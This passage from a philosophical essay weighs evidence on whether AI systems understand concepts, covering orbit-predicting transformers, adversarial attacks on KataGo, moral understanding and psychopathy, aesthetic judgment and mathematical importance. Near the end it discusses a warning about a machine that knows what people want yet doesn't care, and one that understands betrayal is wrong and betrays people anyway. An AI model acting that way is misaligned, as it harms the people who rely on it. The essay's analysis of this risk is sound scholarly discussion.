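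The study does show that these models' definitions were poor evidence of how well they would apply a concept. It doesn't show that the gap is wider than in people, or that it remains in the models of 2026, since the newest models it tested date from early 2025. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 interview with Mitchell discusses a more recent model that solved an old geometry problem by combining two areas of mathematics. That is an impressive application of concepts, but it doesn't settle whether the gap remains, because a system can solve a hard problem and still fail an easy one.

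### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

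They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an *r*² above 0.9999. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances in Newton's way should need only a few examples. This one saw 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest badly.

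The researchers trained the network on forces in thousands of solar systems. They then took its predictions for five samples of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

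They found something similar with networks trained on Othello. When one of these had to reconstruct the board, it often made errors that left the list of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently kept only the parts of the position it needed to find a legal move. This qualifies the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT, because researchers may be able to read a board from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use the whole board in new tasks. The Othello training still helped with a new task, identifying which colour had more discs. After some training on that task, a transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same design without Othello training.

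Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the set-up used by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. The symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike at the start of training than those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

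With 100 positions, the network encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two positions the reverse was true. The paper calls the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For short intervals of time Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

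The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network given only two positions therefore has little to work out except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The sun also had the same mass in every simulation, so the network didn't have to learn how the force depends on that mass. The experiment shows that a transformer can represent gravitational force, but people did part of Newton's work by choosing the network's inputs.

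The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately. Its representation suited its task, and it would be harsh to say it understood nothing about orbits, since Kepler didn't have Newton's law either.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The models received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of their predictions were poor, although any of these models could presumably state Newton's law. For a single planet, the task is simple once one recognises that the values are forces, because force times distance squared is constant. In the sample prompt, this product is about 0.0212 for two of the known values, and a person with a calculator could use it to fill in the others. But writing out 450 results is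 laborious, so the test may have measured whether the models would carry out a long calculation as well as whether they could recognise gravity.

### Illusions and familiar solutions

People also make mistakes that might lead another species to doubt their understanding. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. The lines still look unequal after people measure them. A species whose eyes worked differently might conclude that humans don't understand length.

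Experts can fail because of what they know. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), gave strong chess players a position that contained a familiar way to force checkmate and a quicker, less familiar one. The players found the familiar solution and said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in that solution. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, strong players found the quicker one.

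Nobody concludes from this that the players don't understand chess, or that people who see the illusion don't understand length. Holding machines to a stricter standard would be unfair, but it would also be a mistake to excuse every machine failure as the equivalent of a human illusion.

### When a failure is evidence of missing understanding

Clever Hans's failures were decisive because reading faces explained both his failures and his successes. Mitchell describes a similar case in the interview. An AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, even without seeing them. It had picked up some association between the wording of the questions and the right answers.

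A failure is evidence that understanding is missing to the extent that whatever explains the failure also explains the successes. The Müller-Lyer illusion is only a local gap in people's understanding of length, because whatever makes the lines look unequal doesn't explain how people measure, compare and reason about lengths.

If KataGo's developer is right, KataGo uses the same local method to judge ordinary groups, which it gets right, and groups that form a ring, which it gets wrong. The method therefore accounts for part of its success. In that case KataGo has only a very good approximation of the idea of a safe group, which is a serious gap because that idea is central to Go. But the approximation doesn't explain everything else that KataGo does better than people, and it would be strange to say that KataGo understands nothing about Go.

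How a player responds to correction also helps to distinguish a local gap from a deeper one, because a player who has understood a correction can apply it to cases the teacher never mentioned. A novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, and the different shapes of ring give people no extra trouble. KataGo practised on many examples and still lost to new variants, so by this standard its training had taught it more cases but not the principle behind them.

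Testers also have to make sure that the test measures the right thing. Mitchell distinguishes a system's performance on a test from its competence, which is what it can do. A language model that fails to produce 450 numbers might still have the competence in question. Failures on ordinary questions should also count for more, as a measure of everyday reliability, than failures found only after a long search. Nobody can freeze a grandmaster's mind and train an opponent against it for months, but such an attack might find surprising weaknesses in people too.

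A deliberate search is still useful for finding where a system's understanding fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes one for chess networks trained on sequences of moves. An attacker plays the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply from the network. This should produce few illegal replies from a network that has learned the rules, but a network that has learned only what usually happens in games is likely to fail in unusual ones.

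### Whether a sense of value is what the machines lack

None of this yet shows that a human-like sense of value would have prevented the failures. KataGo did evaluate the position, but it rated a lost position as almost certainly won, and so was more confident than a player with no sense of the position would have been. More search helped only somewhat, because the scores it relied on were also unreliable.

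Fear of losing might not have helped either, since a player who sees no danger has nothing to be afraid of. Concern might help after the game. A person who lost to the same trick twice would be annoyed and want to know why. The copy of KataGo fell for it hundreds of times, but it was frozen, so it couldn't have learned from its losses even if it had minded them. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update a program as its attacker learns. Such a program would need to respond to its losses, but there is no reason to think it would also have to feel bad about them.

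GPT-4o's failed rhyme is a better candidate, because the model could tell that the lines didn't rhyme and produced them anyway. Several of Damasio's patients similarly knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them. A poet who cared about the rhyme would have noticed and tried again. Yet o3-mini rarely disagreed with its own examples, and nobody has shown that it cares more about poetry than GPT-4o does. Being able to check a draft before answering may have the same effect as caring about it.

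Newton and his successors wanted one simple law for many different phenomena, and would have rejected a theory that needed a new formula for every group of solar systems. The orbit network was trained only to predict the next position accurately, so nothing in its training favored a single law. The physicists' preference is an evaluation, since it ranks some explanations above others, and it often comes with a feeling for beauty. But the formula-finding program that Vafa and colleagues used had a crude version of this preference, because it searched for formulas that were both accurate and short. The program had no feeling for beauty, yet it found Newton's law whenever its input came from a method that used the true masses and distances.

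## Ethics, art and mathematics: subjects in which value is part of what is understood

We can check a formula for the force on a planet against measurements, and the rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero could learn from the results of its own games. Ethics has no comparable test of whether someone has acted rightly. People who follow their society's moral code perfectly may still act wrongly, because the code may be a bad one.

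Evaluation also plays a different role in ethics than in chess. A chess player estimates who stands better in order to win, and a program that could calculate every game to the end would need no estimates. But when someone judges that an act is wrong because it is cruel, that judgment is part of what she knows about ethics, not a substitute for a longer calculation. The same is true of judging that a painting is good and, less obviously, that a theorem is important. So a machine can't master these subjects without evaluation. Evaluation isn't enough, though, because a machine could rank acts or paintings just as people do without grasping why one is better than another.

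### Understanding why something is wrong

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person can know that something is wrong without understanding why. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who says that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her because the friend is usually reliable. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she couldn't say why or work out what that implies about eggs and leather.

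Hills treats the missing understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it is wrong to break a promise to drive a neighbour to hospital because he is relying on the lift. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation and put it in her own words. She can draw the verdict from the reason, and she can reach the right verdict in a similar case. If the neighbour's daughter has since offered to drive him, backing out is much less serious. Given a verdict, she can also supply the reason for it.

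Feeling is not on this list. Turing's imagined examination on the sonnet tests much the same abilities. A machine could in principle have all of these abilities, but one that only stored verdicts would lack most of them. So would a model that explained a moral concept well and then misapplied it, as the models in the study of potemkin understanding did with concepts from literature and game theory.

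Hills values moral understanding partly for its role in good character. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass". Eleanor instead relies on her friend for moral guidance.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. A woman whose boss humiliated her in front of her colleagues may see what is wrong with humiliation in a way that no explanation had given her. That is plausible, but it describes how she came to understand. People born unable to feel pain mostly judged others' pain well when they had words or faces to judge from. If experience adds something more, such as noticing a humiliation that nobody has pointed out, it seems to be a further ability, which Hills could add to her list of abilities.

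A more radical objection concerns someone who can do everything on the list but doesn't care, whom philosophers call an amoralist. He says that breaking the promise would be wrong and explains why, but feels no reluctance to break it. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby at least somewhat inclined not to do it. On this view, the amoralist doesn't really judge the act wrong and only uses the word as other people do. Internalists need only make this claim about moral judgment, so it is narrower than Haugeland's claim that understanding language in general requires caring.

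In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defended a version of internalism with a comparison to colour. A woman blind from birth has a machine that lets her feel the colour of a surface on her skin, and she calls ripe tomatoes red as reliably as anyone. Philosophers can still disagree about whether she has mastered the word "red". Smith argued that, in the same way, the amoralist's reliable use of the word "wrong" doesn't settle whether he has mastered it.

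That is fair, but the comparison with red doesn't show that being moved is part of understanding "wrong". An experience of red is plausibly part of understanding "red" because red is a way that things look. Depression makes the claim about "wrong" harder to believe, since a depressed man may see clearly that he ought to visit his sick mother and feel no pull to go. Smith allowed for such cases by saying that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. But then an unmoved machine might also count as irrational rather than ignorant, in which case internalism wouldn't show that it fails to understand.

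### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths look like real amoralists. The diagnosis covers a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose descriptions shaped the modern diagnosis. Cleckley wrote that, except superficially, beauty, goodness, evil and humour had "no actual meaning, no power to move" one sharply intelligent patient. He compared the man to a colour-blind person who can repeat the words but cannot discover that he doesn't understand them.

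In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave psychopaths a task designed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. They treat the rule against hitting as moral and the rule against talking as a convention. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths were much less likely to make this distinction, which he attributed to their lack of empathy. A person who isn't moved by a victim's distress has one less reason to treat hitting differently from talking.

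Surprisingly, though, the psychopaths tended to err by saying that no transgression would be acceptable even if the teacher allowed it, as though every rule were a moral one. Blair suspected that the men, who were in custody, wanted to seem reformed.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions to sort and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, so the offenders could not simply condemn everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

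Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, replied that the new format had changed the task. By his account, Blair had asked the men for their own view, whereas the later study asked them what normal people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society calls wrong without thinking any of them wrong. The format also helped the offenders by telling them how many acts belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out a pattern in how other people use words. Offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, perhaps because they had to rely on their own judgment when the pattern no longer gave them an answer.

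Levy argues, without relying on internalism, that these offenders don't believe the moral judgments they voice. His claim can at least be tested, because he predicts that they would deny that some of the rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain by lying.

The wider evidence suggests that any loss of moral judgment in psychopathy is modest. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for roughly 3% and 1% of the differences between people. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret as ignorance, because an "unusual" choice meant sacrificing one person to save several, which many moral philosophers would defend.

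Some studies find a difference only in what people say they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether the act in each moral dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but their judgments of what was acceptable were no different. Cima and her colleagues (2010) compared psychopathic offenders with other people and concluded similarly that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

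That conclusion may be too simple where the wrong consists in someone's suffering. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire about five areas of morality. Those with higher psychopathy scores showed less support for preventing harm and for fairness, whereas studies of this kind find normal or nearly normal scores for loyalty, authority and purity. These offenders may not see why harm matters, or they may see it and not care, and the questionnaire results fit both explanations. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas miss the problem because they test abstract principles, which people can handle by knowing what the words mean. That study asked separately about causing distress and causing physical harm, and psychopathy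 did affect people's judgments on those questions.

Psychopaths have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. Levy thinks they may therefore not fully grasp what a person is, or what someone loses when another person wrecks her plans. If he is right, they lack some appreciation as well as concern. But what they lack would be a way of representing a life over time, and it isn't obvious that a machine would need feelings to acquire one.

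Psychopaths can't show clearly what happens to moral understanding without feeling, because they have reduced empathy but plenty of other emotions. In a 1997 experiment by Blair, which Sackris describes, psychopathic men had a weaker skin response than other men to pictures of crying faces, but a normal response to pictures of sharks and snakes. Sackris also doubts that people have a separate faculty of moral judgment that could fail while the rest of their judgment stays sound. Still, if moral knowledge depended closely on empathy, psychopaths should do far worse on moral questions than they do.

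### Moral advice from a language model

Levy's anthropologist is much like a language model, which learns from text how people use moral words. Such a model can use them very well. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*.

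Lay readers might miss subtle flaws, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited people with relevant training. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared in the column after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style. Their readers were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. None of the readers knew who had written which reply.

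On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the model's advice scored 0.11 higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When readers saw both replies and had to pick one, they chose the model's 57% of the time. The public preferred it most clearly, at 59.6%. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them did this version of the task, so their true preference could favor either side.

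In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants chose a human adviser 72.6% of the time when they saw only the dilemma. The figure fell to 53.2% when they could read both replies and knew who had written each, and to 46.3% when they did not know. Much of the resistance to a machine's moral advice therefore seems to come from expectations about machines, as with Jefferson and the sonnets.

But finding advice useful doesn't show that it is right, or that whatever wrote it understood the reasons it gives. Style can also account for much of a reader's approval. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral explanations without knowing their source. The raters tended to find GPT-4's explanations more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic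 Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the model's advantage came from how it wrote. Because Meincke and colleagues chose to match Appiah's style, their result is harder to dismiss in this way.

Models can also be worse at the anthropologist's job than they appear. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people had rated 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. Predictions can be wrong even when the correlation is perfect, as would happen if people rated three acts 3, 5 and 7 and a model predicted 1, 5 and 9. The two models date from 2022 and 2024, so their errors are weak evidence about current systems.

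Hills's list would give a better test of moral understanding than high ratings for advice. Testers could change a morally relevant fact in a dilemma and, separately, an irrelevant one, then check whether the verdict and the explanation both change only in the first case.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* warns of a machine that knows what people want and doesn't care. Such a machine needs much less than moral understanding, because what people want is a fact about them that an anthropologist or an amoralist could learn. An internalist may deny that the machine makes genuine moral judgments, but it would still predict people just as accurately. So the supplement's distinction between knowing and caring holds even if Smith is right about moral language. The supplement does leave out an intermediate case, a machine that understands why betrayal is wrong and betrays people anyway.

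Understanding ethics therefore requires appreciation as well as evaluation. A system that only ranked acts exactly as people do would repeat their mistakes without being able to find them, whereas someone who grasps the reasons can notice when a verdict doesn't follow from them. The evidence from psychopaths gives some reason to think that feeling helps people acquire appreciation, particularly where suffering is concerned, but little reason to think that only feeling could. Being moved by moral reasons seems more a part of being good than of understanding what goodness requires.

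### Judging a painting one hasn't seen

Richard Wollheim thought art was stricter than ethics in this respect. His acquaintance principle, set out in *Art and Its Objects*, says that judgments of aesthetic value, unlike moral knowledge, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can hardly be passed from one person to another.

Ordinary speech supports him. It sounds odd to say "It's a beautiful film, though I haven't seen it", and most people would add "apparently" or "they say". Kant had made a similar point about a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful. The public and his friends can't persuade him otherwise, and he changes his mind only when practice has sharpened his own judgment.

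Critics reply that the sentence may sound odd because of how we talk, not because of what we can know. Saying "The soup is delicious" also suggests that the speaker has tasted it, but a waiter who has watched forty customers finish their bowls surely knows that it's good. People choose films, concerts and holidays by recommendation, which would be foolish if they couldn't gain knowledge that way. It is also reasonable to believe that the statue of Zeus at Olympia was magnificent, though nobody alive has seen it.

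The principle also fits poorly with works that aren't mainly for looking at. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. Someone who has only heard about it can judge whether the joke was a good one. For many other works, a photograph or recording does nearly as well as the original, so "first-hand" experience has to include experience of reproductions.

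In a 2003 article, Malcolm Budd suggested that the principle may be true of appreciation. Another person can pass on the knowledge that a painting is good, but appreciating the painting involves finding it good in experiencing it. Robert Hopkins proposed instead that we can get the knowledge second-hand but a norm forbids us to rely on it, much as a crossword solver could look up the answers but would miss the point. On Hopkins's reading, the principle is about how people should engage with art and doesn't limit what a machine could know.

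At least two kinds of machine predict taste. A film recommender may work entirely from viewing records, suggesting a film because people who liked the same films as you also liked that one. It has no information about what happens in any film, so it predicts taste without understanding anything about cinema. The other kind uses the work itself. In 2022 the research group LAION trained a program to predict how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10, and used it to select attractive images for training picture generators. The program scores pictures that no person has rated, and because it works from the pictures themselves, it is closer to being acquainted with its subject than Eleanor is with ethics when she asks her friend.

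A model trained to predict people's ratings of paintings still falls short of judgment, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Because it was trained to match the ratings, it is by definition mistaken whenever it differs from them. A critic can differ from the public and be right, as some of the critics who defended the Impressionists in the 1870s were. That requires reasons drawn from the paintings, whereas the model has no way to tell the public's mistakes from its own.

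Language models offer reasons, and picture generators have far exceeded many people's expectations. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that as recently as 2020 some people believed no machine could make a picture that a moderately knowledgeable viewer would take for human art. That belief was testable and proved false. They add that a mind could be intelligent without a human sense of beauty. But making pictures that please people shows only that a system has learned what pleases them, and it can learn that through evaluation.

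Understanding art requires appreciating it, and the case that this takes feeling is stronger than in ethics, because part of what is good about many works is the experience of them. A listener who gets no pleasure from music, like BW, may be able to explain how a late change of key prepares the ending and predict which performance will move an audience. But if the passage is good partly because of how it feels to hear it, this listener knows about that part only from other people. A machine without experiences would be in the same position with every work whose value lies in how it feels to experience it, though not with Duchamp's joke or the plan of a detective story. It could still grasp a great deal about such a work, including things its admirers had missed.

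### Which theorems matter

Mathematics looks like the subject best suited to machines, because a proof is either valid or not. Programs such as Lean can check a proof step by step if someone has written it in a formal language. Mathematics, like chess, has its own measure of success.

Proving a mathematical statement does not show that it is important. It can be proved that 34,957 plus 70,764 is 105,721, but no journal would publish the result. A computer could produce such truths endlessly. Mathematicians spend their careers on a tiny selection of truths, and much of their skill is in choosing which ones to study.

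In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, described his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved one major theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. They warned students off because they thought he would leave little to prove. He came to think that his papers had given people answers when they wanted understanding. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and the field grew.

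Thurston drew the same lesson from the four-colour theorem, the result that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy because it didn't help people understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether it was true.

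In *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research*, Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2018, imagines a program that teaches itself mathematics up to the level of graduate textbooks, after which mathematicians everywhere download copies. He is mainly interested in how machines that can prove theorems would affect mathematicians' sense of value. Mathematicians judge a problem partly by how it connects with others, but also by how hard it has been to solve, so a conjecture gains prestige when everyone has failed to prove it for a century. Machines that made proofs easy to produce would unsettle that standard.

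His thought experiment is now less fanciful. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs in Lean. It warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, a report by The Next Web, the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. If these results hold up, they are remarkable, but they are weak evidence that the model can tell what matters, because mathematicians already considered both topics important. Lean can check whether the formal proofs are valid, but not which manuscripts deserve a month of a specialist's time.

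Developers could try to train a model to judge importance directly by showing it pairs of papers from the same field and year and rewarding it for picking the one that later received more citations. The model would resemble the program that scores pictures and share its weakness. Hermann Grassmann published much of what became linear algebra in 1844, and almost nobody read it for decades. A model trained on the citations of the 1850s would have learned to rank his book low. If Venkatesh is right that automation will change what mathematicians value, their past preferences will also become a poorer guide just when the models are in use.

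Mathematics, however, offers a program something better to learn from than a record of taste. A theorem can shorten the proofs of many others, or show that two subjects are really one, and a program with a large enough library of formal proofs could measure some of this itself. It would then learn its sense of value from the subject, as AlphaZero did, and it might have recognized the value of Grassmann's work. This wouldn't capture everything Thurston cared about, because a lemma ten thousand pages long might greatly shorten a machine's library without helping mathematicians understand anything better.

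Evaluation is enough to find a proof, then, because a program only has to rank possible next steps by how likely they are to lead to one. Judging which results matter requires appreciation, because a result often matters for what it explains. Nothing in Thurston's account suggests that a judge of explanations must also enjoy them, though enjoyment is surely why people keep looking for them. But if the explanations are for people, a machine that chose problems well would have to know what puzzles people and what would make it clear to them. It could learn this as a good teacher does, by watching where people get stuck.
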